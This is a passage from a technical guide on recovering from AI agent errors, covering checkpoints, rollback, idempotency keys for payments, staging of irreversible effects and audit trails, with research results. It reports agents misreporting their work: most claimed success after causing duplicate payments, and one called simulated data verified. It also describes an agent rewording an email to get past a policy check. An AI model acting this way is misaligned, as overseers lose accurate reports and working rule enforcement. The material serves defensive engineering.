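Checkpoints are safest in a separate account whose password neither the agent nor its harness holds. A small service under that account can accept new checkpoints and block attempts to overwrite or delete old ones, while a fixed schedule or a named person handles deletion. Hermes keeps its checkpoints in the user's home directory, which is fine for undoing a bad edit but doesn't provide a backup, because an agent with a command line and the user's permissions could erase them.

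Full snapshots also need protection from unauthorized reading, because they copy whatever is on the disk, including passwords and access keys. The documentation of Crabbox, a tool for running agents' commands on rented machines, advises users to delete checkpoints they no longer need. It adds that users cannot delete snapshots of Cloudflare containers, which expire only 30 days after creation or last use, so any key in one must be replaced.

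## Rolling back a run and continuing from an earlier point

Restoring a checkpoint often takes less than a second, but the restored agent has the same model and instructions, so it may well make the same mistake again. A useful rollback removes the damage and changes something about the next attempt.

### The procedure

Suppose the refund agent misreads order 4417 as 4471, looks up 4471 and requests a refund on it. A rollback would go like this:

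1. Notice the error. Before the payment goes out, a check finds that the name on the order differs from the name on the complaint.
2. Stop the run. The harness refuses the payment and starts no further tool calls. It also saves the current state, so that staff can study it or reverse the rollback.
3. Find where the error entered. In the trace, 4471 first appears in the lookup request, so the error entered with the first model call.
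4. Choose the latest checkpoint before that point, which here is the start of the run. In a longer run, going back further would throw away sound work.
5. Look for effects that the checkpoint does not cover. If a payment or an email has gone out since then, the shop has to deal with it separately.
6. Restore the context and the environment to the same moment, but leave the audit log and the record of used approvals alone.
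7. Add a note about the failed attempt: "An earlier attempt looked up order 4471, which belongs to another customer. The complaint names order 4417."
8. Resume, with a limit. After two or three rollbacks, the harness should pass the case to a person.

Step 3 is the hard one in a long run. If a program can test for the error, such as by checking whether a file is still intact, the operator can use binary search. A one-hour run with a checkpoint every two minutes has 30 checkpoints. Testing the middle one shows which half of the run the error first appeared in, and repeating this on the remaining checkpoints locates it in at most five tests. This works only if the error persisted after it first appeared.

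No such test exists for a wrong belief in the agent's context, so a person or a model has to read the trace, and the obvious mistake may not be the original one. In 88 failed runs, Wang and colleagues compared the point where they judged the error to have entered with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. They placed the error at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 (by a median of three steps), and later in 11. Going back a few steps further than seems necessary adds little work and makes the rollback more likely to remove the original error.

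### Rollback and its alternatives

| Response | What it changes | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Repeats the failed call | A passing fault, such as a dropped connection | The action happens twice |
| Replan | Only the steps still to come | The plan is wrong but the files and data are sound | The wrong belief stays in the context |
| Roll back | Returns context and environment to a chosen point | Good early work, then damage | The chosen point still contains the error |
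| Start again | Returns everything to the beginning | Short runs, or an error in the first steps | Sound work is lost |

When agents get stuck, they mostly retry or replan. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, replanning typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

### AgentRewind

AgentRewind, the system by Zhuang and colleagues that saves an agent's context and project folder together, lets the agent itself decide when to go back and how far:

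1. The agent calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what it did after each one.
2. It picks a checkpoint and writes a note about the attempt it is abandoning, such as which ideas turned out to be false and what to try instead.
3. AgentRewind restores the folder and the context. It takes earlier model replies and tool results from its log and runs nothing again, so no earlier action happens twice.
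4. It adds the notes from all abandoned attempts to the restored context, and the agent continues.

To test this, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in a fixed order and describes only the first failure. The run ends when the work meets every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement.

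The comparison covered four strategies. An agent could continue from its current state, or start again with notes from its earlier attempts. It could also continue under a safety review, in which a small model checked every action and blocked those it judged unsafe. The fourth strategy was AgentRewind. These are the final success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
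|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage over starting again was not statistically significant. Safety review did poorly with GPT-5.4, but this was probably due more to the particular reviewer than to reviewing actions in general, since that reviewer also blocked an action whenever its own reply was unreadable.

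One task shows where AgentRewind's advantage comes from. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. The catalogue program, run with a wrong setting, overwrote those six with valid images. The agent that continued from there made new malformed files that did not match the originals. The agent that started again recovered the originals every time but lost its library repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, used the right setting and finished.

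Leaving out part of the procedure can be worse than not rolling back at all. GPT-5.4's success rate was 62.2% when it continued without rolling back. Restoring the context but not the files lowered the rate to 43.9%, and restoring both but dropping the notes lowered it to 51.2%. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%.

MettleBench suits rollback because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, and a checker tells the agent when it has failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, AgentRewind solved about 74 of 89 tasks, compared with 70 for continuing and 63 for starting again. The agents had no limit on steps or tokens, so the results do not show which strategy is best for a fixed budget.

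### Keeping the lesson but not the old facts

Notes from an abandoned attempt can mislead the agent on its next one. For example, if the refund agent updates the database and then notes that "order 4417 is marked as refunded", the note becomes false when a rollback restores the database. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this problem. Its notes contain the goal, facts about how the environment works, milestones that earlier attempts reached, and the reasons the last attempt failed. They leave out the agent's current state, which comes only from the checkpoint.

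The agent in this system can request a rollback, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer is the same model with different instructions, and it also checks the run every four to eight steps without being asked. If it approves a rollback, another model call narrows the search to the part of the run where the mistake probably lies, and a further call picks the latest checkpoint in that part that is free of the obstacle.

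Yu and colleagues tested the system on household tasks, science experiments and general questions that require tools. Average success rose from 39.2% to 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, from 62.9% to 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3, and from 71.9% to 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. On the science tasks, the agents rolled back only about once per task, and Qwen3.8-27B reached 79.7% with the full system, 75.6% with notes but no rollback, and 74.2% with rollback but no notes. As with AgentRewind, rollback helps little without the notes. These models are all weaker than the best now available, so the gains may differ in size with stronger models.

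If an agent's notes are kept through a rollback, a mistake in them can keep affecting what it does. In one household task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It could hold only one object, and it picked up a hand towel first, so every later attempt to take something returned "Nothing happens." The notes wrongly recorded that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback returned the agent to a point where its hand was empty, but it picked up the towel again and still avoided the cloth because of the notes. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks, six of them to the same checkpoint.

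The instructions told the model to state the conditions under which something failed, but it named the wrong ones. They also told it to avoid checkpoints it had already tried, but it treated a higher count of attempts as better and preferred those checkpoints. A few lines of ordinary code in the harness could enforce the second instruction, but the first needs a reviewer with access to the agent's actual state.

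### Faults that a restore would replay

The reviewer's instructions in that system include the rule "Rollback cannot fix a belief." The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest how often this rule applies. Restoring the agent's own state would have repaired 35 of them. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, so a restore would have repeated the fault. The remaining four involved shared state that a local restore does not reach.

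In ten of the runs, for example, a manager agent had garbled the task or replaced it with a different one before giving it to its team. Rolling the team back to its first step would have restarted it on the same wrong task.

Most of the runs contained evidence against the error that the agents didn't use. In 41 runs, this evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. This suggests that a rollback note should quote the contradicting evidence from the trace as well as warn that the last attempt went wrong. Such a note might have rescued some of the 56 runs, because it can change a plan in a way that restoring an earlier state alone cannot.

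These counts are rough. No human has yet checked a sample of the model-generated records, and nobody reran the agents to see whether a restore would have worked. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study offers little guidance on agents that send payments and messages.

### What recovery is worth over a long run

Wang and colleagues also give a small model of why recovery matters, with rates they chose for illustration. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03. A contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 and recovers with probability *r*. The chances of being in each of the two surviving states after one more step are:

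clean (next) = 0.97 × clean + *r* × contaminated

contaminated (next) = 0.03 × clean + (0.95 − *r*) × contaminated

Starting from a clean run and repeating this 100 times gives:

| Recovery rate *r* per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Increasing the recovery rate *r* from 0 to 0.25 raises survival from about 0.1 to about 0.6, because a contaminated run then has a 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 83% chance of recovering before it fails. Even increasing *r* to 0.05 helps as much as halving the error rate while *r* stays at 0. An operator whose agents never recover should probably work on recovery before trying to make each step slightly more accurate.

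The model assumes that recovery costs nothing and never disturbs a clean run. The second assumption can be badly wrong.

### Interventions that spoil good runs

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. It rated a sample from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, at most three times per run. With these rollbacks, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on 100 questions that each required several facts fell from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at about 70%.

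The arithmetic explains how a good predictor can do so much harm. If a share *f* of runs would fail without intervention, the intervention rescues a share *s* of those, and it spoils a share *d* of the others, then

change in success rate = *fs* − (1 − *f*)*d*

Rollback produces a net gain only if *f*, the share of runs that would fail without it, is greater than *d* / (*s* + *d*), where *s* is the share of failing runs it rescues and *d* is the share of good runs it spoils. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 refund runs would fail, and rollback rescues 60% of them, or 30 runs. If it also spoils 2% of the 950 good runs, the shop loses 19, for a net gain of 11. If it spoils 4%, the shop loses 38, for a net loss of 8. The more reliable the agent, the fewer unnecessary rollbacks it takes to cancel the gain.

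The formula also predicted a case where intervening helped. In a household simulation, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of its tasks. In a 50-task pilot, *s* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so intervention should help when the failure rate is above 82%. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best of four variants raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

Nearly all the harm on the question tasks came from interventions in the first two steps. An agent that already had the right answer would often abandon it and start an unnecessary search. Vasudev and colleagues therefore suggest not intervening before the third step. That rule would not work for the refund agent, which sends its payment in the second step, but the harness can hold that payment without undoing anything.

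AgentRewind did much better on this count. Across three runs of each task with GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 69 runs where continuing failed and failed in only 6 where continuing succeeded. The likely reason is that on MettleBench the agent had usually just learned from a checker that its work was wrong, while Vasudev and colleagues' harness acted on a forecast. Operators should roll back when there is evidence of an error, such as a failed test or two records that disagree, and treat a forecast only as a reason to look more closely.

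Waiting is often reasonable too, because agents repair many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors in both successful and failed runs, and the agents resolved 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They resolved 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, but the two sets of tasks used different agents. Wang and colleagues found no full repairs, but they had selected runs that failed. If the next few actions are easy to undo, the operator can give the agent a few steps to correct itself, but if they include a payment or a deletion, the harness should stop the run at once.

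### Rehearsing a restore

An operator should find out whether a restore works before it is needed. A drill for the refund agent could go like this:

1. Copy the agent and its database, and replace the payment and email services with stand-ins that only record requests.
2. Plant a known error at a known step, such as an outdated lookup result or a wrong order number. Leave some runs untouched.
3. Let each run continue for a step or two so that the error can spread, then make two identical copies of its state.
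4. Let one copy continue, and roll the other back with the usual procedure and the usual staff.
5. Compare the order records and the recorded payments with the correct result, without relying on the agent's report. Check also that the log of the failed attempt survived and that no used approval has become valid again.

The paired copies matter because they show which runs the rollback rescued and which would have succeeded anyway. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* to test a milder remedy, in which the agent looked at its surroundings again after an outdated or missing observation. They used the results to train a rule for when to look again. On new tasks, the rule raised success from 211 to 220 of 300 runs and never interrupted an agent whose observations were correct. Their agent always gave the same reply to the same input, but most deployed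 agents don't, so an operator should repeat each pair several times.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar test starting from 50 failed runs. Continuing the runs rescued 4, and AgentRewind rescued 15. AgentRewind failed to rescue the other 35, so the procedure needs a point at which a person takes over.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. For a reliable agent, this is too few unless the operator plants errors, since 50 refund runs with a 5% failure rate would contain only two or three failures. Runs without planted errors matter just as much, because they show how often rollback spoils a good run. In the refund example, rollback stops being worthwhile once it spoils more than about 3.2% of good runs. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is lower, the shop would need about 95 good runs with none spoiled. A new model or prompt can change these rates, so the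 shop should repeat the drill after each change.

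## Handling payments, messages and other effects that a rollback cannot undo

A rollback does not undo external effects, such as a payment or an email sent after the checkpoint. The shop can prevent such an effect from happening twice, offset it with another action, or delay it until a check has passed. But it first has to know whether the effect happened, and after a dropped connection it may not know.

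### The lost acknowledgement

Suppose the agent requests the $40 refund on order 4417 and gets a timeout error instead of a reply. The agent would get the same error in three different cases. The request may never have reached the payment service. The service may have paid the refund but its reply was lost, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the service will pay the refund a minute from now.

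Giving up protects the shop's money but may leave the customer without a refund. Otherwise, the shop can retry blindly, ask the payment service first, or retry with an idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out only once. The table shows how many refunds the customer ends up with, assuming that the service would accept a second refund on the same order:

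| What happened to the first request | Blind retry | Ask first, retry if there is no refund | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The service paid, but the reply got lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It is still in a queue | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that checks whether a refund has been made before retrying will still issue a duplicate if its first request is queued. The service correctly reports that it has made no refund, so the agent retries, and both requests go through.

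*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that more careful checking doesn't solve this. A request may have been lost, or the service may still carry it out after a delay. Until the delay ends, every query returns the same answer in both cases, so an agent that relies on queries has to treat them the same way. If it waits and then retries so that a lost payment still goes through, it will pay twice whenever a request is delayed for longer than that wait.

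The exception is a service with a known maximum delay. If the payment service handles every request within two minutes and its list of refunds is at most one minute out of date, the agent can wait three minutes, check the list, and safely retry if the refund is missing. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

### How keys work

A key avoids the problem because the service, which knows what it has done, makes the decision:

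1. The harness creates a key, saves it and sends it with the refund request.
2. The payment service has no record of the key, so it pays and stores the result under the key.
3. The reply gets lost. The harness sends the same request again with the same key.
4. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

If the original request was in a queue and arrives after the retry, it also carries a known key and has no effect.

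Services set their own rules for idempotency keys. The payment company Stripe returns an error if the details of a repeated request differ from the original, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. It may also delete a key after 24 hours, and then treats a request with that key as new. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* page, which covers refunds, also gives 24 hours as the default. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, but Chargebee keeps them for only 30 minutes, according to Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*. An operator who restores a crashed agent an hour later could therefore cause Chargebee to carry out a request twice, even with the right key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises customers to retry with the same key for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened.

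Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. For example, marking an order as "refunded" a second time changes nothing. Li's simulated billing service also rejects a second full refund of the same charge. A shop whose payment service does this is protected against duplicate full refunds, but it could still send a $15 refund on a $40 charge twice.

### When the agent changes the key

A key works only if the retry carries the same one. An ordinary program can repeat a request exactly after a restart, but a restored agent's model writes the request again and may write it differently. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word doesn't fully prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the choice. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give an example:

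1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank pays.
2. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
3. The agent framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment.
4. The agent requests the payment again with a new reference number. The bank has no record of that number, so it pays another $500.

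The researchers tested this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The bank paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. These results show that the fault can occur, but ten runs with one model are too few to estimate how common it is.

Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related faults in 12 agent frameworks and products. CrewAI re-sent users' emails, and retries in the automation tool n8n led to repeated charges. Some of the other reports are only loosely related, such as one that Cursor's undo function reverted the work of other agents.

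Their proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number have changed, ACRFence returns the old result without calling the service. If the amount or the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. Zheng and colleagues had not evaluated this remedy, and they acknowledge that the language model could make mistakes or be misled by input designed to deceive it.

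A simpler option is for the refund shop's harness to choose the key. It can build the key from the purpose of the payment, for example `complaint-2093-refund-4417`, so that a restored agent's request gets the same key however the model words it. If the agent now requests $45 instead of $40, a service with Stripe's rule will return an error, and the harness can pass the case to a person.

Computing the key from the exact content of the call is less safe, because changing one word in an email would produce a new key. It can also block a legitimate action, because if the agent needs to make two identical calls, the service will carry out only one.

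The harness should use the key as part of a fixed procedure:

1. Before sending the request, it writes the refund, the key and the status "unknown" to a log that rollbacks leave alone.
2. It sends the request. If a reply arrives, it records the result.
3. If no reply arrives, it retries with the same key and the same details for as long as the service keeps the key.
4. If it still has no answer, it asks the service for all refunds on the order. If the refund is there, the matter is settled. If the list is empty, a person takes over, because the request may still be in a queue.
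5. It allows the database update and the email only once it has a confirmed result.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that handles crashes in much the same way. The runtime records the intended action before sending anything. After a crash, it treats an unconfirmed effect as unknown, checks for a receipt if the service offers one, and never blindly repeats the request.

To keep a restore from reviving a spent approval, the service that accepts approvals should itself record each use and reject a second one.

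### How often agents recover

An agent that fails after a lost reply may have been unable to do the task in the first place. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. They then calculate

recovery rate = pairs where both runs succeeded / pairs where the normal run succeeded

The main study covered 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. It paired each normal run with a faulty run, in which the service carried out an action but its reply was lost. Of the 2,880 normal runs, 2,406 (83.5%) succeeded. The paired faulty run also succeeded in 1,124 of those cases, a recovery rate of 46.7%. With blind retry, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect.

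The agents in that study used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, two small models that are now old. Sah and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs. These were the recovery rates:

| Method | Llama models | Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Keys on every call, but only some services honour them | 53.5% | 33.2% |
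| Keys on every call, and every service honours them | Not tested | 97.2% |

Keys prevented every duplicate in the three workflows where the service honoured them. Three more workflows were safe for other reasons, such as Git not allowing the same release tag to be created twice. In the remaining six, the service ignored the keys, which explains the small average gain. With only 12 workflows, the gain over blind retry was not statistically significant in either group of models. When every service honoured keys, the duplicates disappeared, and the 21 remaining failures came from invalid or empty model responses.

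The blind-retry method resent a failed call up to three times after any error, so the newer models' low recovery rates probably depend more on that rule than on the models' judgement. The rates don't show that newer models handle lost replies worse. Li's tests let the model decide whether to resend a call, and strong models did far better.

Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with billing, email, ticketing and other services. Nine recent models carried out tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, with an instruction to do everything exactly once. A program introduced a fault at a chosen request and then counted the effects in a record that the agent could not access. This share of runs ended with a duplicate:

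| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in a queue | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of these averages because it had completed only part of the test.

The strongest models almost always checked before retrying, which is enough to prevent a duplicate when only the reply was lost. When the request was still queued, they checked, found nothing and retried too soon. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate, because nearly all of them allowed for the delay in the service's listing but not for the time the request spent in the queue. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets a normal success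 message and has no reason to check.

A harness can enforce longer waits, but the time needed depends on the queue. When every queued request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to the correct number of effects in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait achieved only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When keys were available for every action and the harness attached them, 94% of runs had the correct number of effects, and the average run took a minute and a half.

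Offering optional keys on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents attached them in 98% of runs. In the queued-request tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for instance by adding "retry1" to it, and both led to a duplicate. Agents rarely changed keys here because they still had the original key in their context, whereas the restored agents in the ACRFence test had lost it.

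Some apparently sensible safeguards made things worse:

- When agents had no way to check whether an action had happened, they mostly asked a person, and 13% of runs with a fault ended in a duplicate. When they could check, the figure was 28% or more, because they trusted a check that missed queued requests.
- One version of the harness promised to check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked a person in only 3% of runs with a queued request, down from 12%, and its duplicates in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.
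- Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically. When LIMBO's harness did this without keys, the share of runs with the correct number of effects fell from 72% to 50%, since the duplicate had often happened before the model received any error.

The shop should therefore turn off automatic retries for payments unless the library sends the same key each time. Stripe's libraries can generate keys for their own retries.

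Agents also rarely reported their duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent described the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. This is another reason to compare the shop's records with the payment service's statement.

These percentages come from faults deliberately introduced into simulated services, so they don't predict how many duplicates a real shop would get. They do show that a stronger model is a good remedy for lost replies, while queued and repeated requests need a service that accepts keys.

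### Four types of effect

Keys ensure that an action happens once, but they don't help if it was the wrong action. The remedy for a wrong action depends on the type of effect it had. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies tool calls by whether another action can undo them and whether they can be delayed. A slightly simplified version has four types.

An operator can undo a reversible effect, such as a change to an order's status in the shop's database, by restoring the old value. A compensable effect needs a new action to offset it, and some cost may remain, as when a hotel keeps a cancellation fee. A deferrable effect, such as publishing a report at the end of a task, can wait because the agent's next steps don't depend on it. An irreversible effect has no dependable remedy. Vanlightly's example is an email sent to the wrong person, who cannot unread it.

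The types overlap. An email is deferrable until it is sent and irreversible afterwards. Deleting a server is reversible if the operator has a recent snapshot and irreversible otherwise. A $40 refund to the wrong customer is compensable only if the customer returns the money when asked. The customer may refuse, so the shop should treat the refund as irreversible.

### Compensation and sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to handle database transactions that run so long that they delay other users' transactions. Each long transaction is split into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. Either all of the shorter transactions finish, or the system runs compensating transactions to make up for those that finished.

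Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of an agent that books a holiday. As a saga, the booking might go like this:

1. The agent reserves a hotel. The harness stores the confirmation and the request that would cancel it.
2. The agent reserves a car, and the harness again stores the cancellation request.
3. The agent tries to reserve a flight, but the airline has no seats left.
4. The harness cancels the car and then the hotel. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.
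5. It records any cancellation fee as a remaining cost.

The confirmation email cannot be cancelled, so the agent has to send it last. If the agent had sent it after reserving the hotel, the traveller might already have booked time off work. Other people can also act on the earlier steps before the saga finishes. For example, the hotel may turn another guest away because of a room that the agent later cancels.

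A cancellation is itself an external effect, so its reply can get lost too. The cancellation needs a different key from the reservation, and a person has to take over if it keeps failing. Developers should write the cancellation requests in advance so that the agent doesn't have to invent them after a failure.

UndoBench shows what can happen without prepared remedies. In one test, Sah and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 and interrupted four workflows halfway through a change. Blind retry and ordinary keys recovered none of the runs that the agents could otherwise complete. Checking first recovered 25.9%, all in one cloud workflow, where the check showed that the new service already existed and the agent could carry on. In the Git workflow, the interruption left behind a lock file that the agent had no prepared way to remove. The benchmark had no registered reverse actions, so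 it didn't test sagas.

### Staging

Staging means holding an effect back until the work it belongs to has passed a check. Atomix does this with effects that can wait or that nobody could undo, and lets reversible ones happen at once. A booking would go like this:

1. The agent reserves the hotel, the car and the flight. Atomix makes the real reservations and keeps a way to cancel each one.
2. The agent requests the confirmation email. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
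3. When the agent has finished this piece of work, the harness closes the group of actions, and nobody can add to it.
4. Atomix applies its commit rule. If the group passes, Atomix releases the email and accepts the reservations as final.
5. If any step has failed, Atomix deletes the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

Under the commit rule, Atomix releases a closed group only after all earlier work on anything the group read or changed has finished. It also rejects the group if something the group read has since changed, and operators can add their own checks. Suppose one of the shop's agents is cancelling order 4417 while another prepares a refund on it. The refund has to wait until the cancellation finishes. If the cancellation changes the order record, Atomix rejects the refund, and the second agent has to start again from the updated record.

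Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated retail customer service with GPT-4.1, an older model. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, far more than a real shop would expect. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. With checkpoint replay, which restores saved state and runs the work again, it completed 16 (53%), a statistical tie. The other six methods, including sagas, reached at most 7%. A larger comparison, with 114 runs per method and fewer faults, also ended in a tie, with 58.8% for Atomix and 53.5% for checkpoint replay.

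The advantage of staging was much clearer for irreversible messages. In 500 runs per method, the agent requested a message but the work around it then failed or became invalid, so the message should not have gone out:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 of 500 |
| Sagas | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix with the message labelled as the wrong type | 300 of 500 |

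Atomix sent no invalid messages, and in a separate test every method delivered all 500 valid ones, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything. Two other methods also sent no invalid messages, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of special code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The main practical risk is mislabelling a tool, since someone has to classify every one correctly. An agent can also bypass the staging if it reaches the mail server by another route. The prototype runs in a single process, so a company with agents on many machines would need further engineering.

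Atomix also can't release several irreversible effects as one unit, so a refund can go out and the email service can then fail. The shop should release the payment first, wait for a confirmed result, update the order and only then release the email. A refund without an email is better for the customer than an email about a refund that never arrives. This sequence also lets the harness insert the real confirmation number, which the agent didn't have when it wrote the email.

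*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses staging to check a whole task for violations that no single call would reveal. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Reading logs and informing the team are both normal, but together they could leak the key.

Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy and puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. It records which earlier results went into each of them. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the changes, the messages and their origins together, then either releases or discards them. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

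In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect. Versions of existing defences, such as output filters and checks on single calls, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, and wrote the versions of the other defences themselves. The result supports checking the whole task, but it is weak evidence of how often Cordon would miss violations in ordinary use.

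Staging only gives the shop time to check, so a held payment for the wrong order will still go out unless a check catches the mistake before release.

### Choosing a method

Developers should treat a tool's effects as irreversible until they know otherwise. If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the shop has to decide whether it would be worse to repeat an action or to leave it undone. A second refund costs money, so an employee should check whether an uncertain payment went through before anyone repeats it. A duplicate confirmation email is only a nuisance, so resending it may be better than leaving the customer without one.

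| Type of effect | Before the action | If the reply gets lost | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as an order's status | Save the old value | Read the current value and set it again if necessary | Restore the old value |
| Compensable, such as a hotel reservation | Prepare the cancellation and attach a key | Retry with the same key | Cancel with a separate key and record any fee |
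| Deferrable, such as a report for publication | Hold it until the whole task has passed its checks | Once released, treat it as one of the other types | Delete it if it is still on hold |
| Irreversible, and the service accepts keys, such as a card refund | Hold it, check it, and attach a key that the harness stores | Retry with the same key until it expires, then ask the service | Ask the recipient to return the money, and record any loss |
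| Irreversible, and the service doesn't accept keys, such as many emails | Hold it, check it, and turn off automatic retries | Look for it after the service's stated delay; if it isn't there, ask a person or accept a possible duplicate | Send a correction |

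## Turning records into an audit trail that outsiders can rely on

All the controls described so far leave records. The shop's engineers can usually trust these records because they run the systems that write them, but an auditor or a customer's bank has less reason to. The shop might have edited the records, or its harness might never have recorded events that reflect badly on the shop. An audit trail is a record that lets someone outside the team establish what was done, what did it, and who authorized it.

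An audit trail for outsiders has to meet stricter requirements than a debugging log. It has to be complete, so the shop can't keep only a sample of its payment records or leave out requests that a monitor refused. It has to connect each action to the person who authorized it, such as the manager who set the $50 limit for refunds without approval. It has to be protected against later changes, including changes by the shop itself. It also has to be kept where the agent can't reach it, preferably by somebody outside the team that runs the agent.

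Even experts can blame the wrong component when the log doesn't clearly show what produced an output. Wang and colleagues looked at 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these runs for a benchmark mostly blamed a different agent.

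### What an auditor has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, break an auditor's verdict into five parts and argue that each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the refund agent's records could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log contains a refund call but no amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier request that a monitor refused |
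| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | A $60 refund has no record of an approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the payment tool but not the agent or the person behind the call |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Any employee with database access could have edited it |

Lifecycle coverage is probably the easiest to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewords the email and gets a person to approve the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent got around a rule.

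A check against a rule can have three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to decide whether the agent followed a rule that requires approval, however many other events it contains. The shop should therefore list its rules and work out which fields each one needs before designing the log.

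Nian and colleagues also group the available methods by when they are used. Before deployment, a code scan can detect likely gaps, such as a payment tool with no logging. During a run, a monitor can enforce the rules and record each decision. Afterwards, an auditor can try to recover what happened from the surviving evidence. Enforcement contributes most because it alone can create protected evidence as the agent acts. A scan can't show what the agent will do in a run, and an auditor can't recover a field that nobody recorded.

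The researchers offer evidence for each method, of uneven strength:

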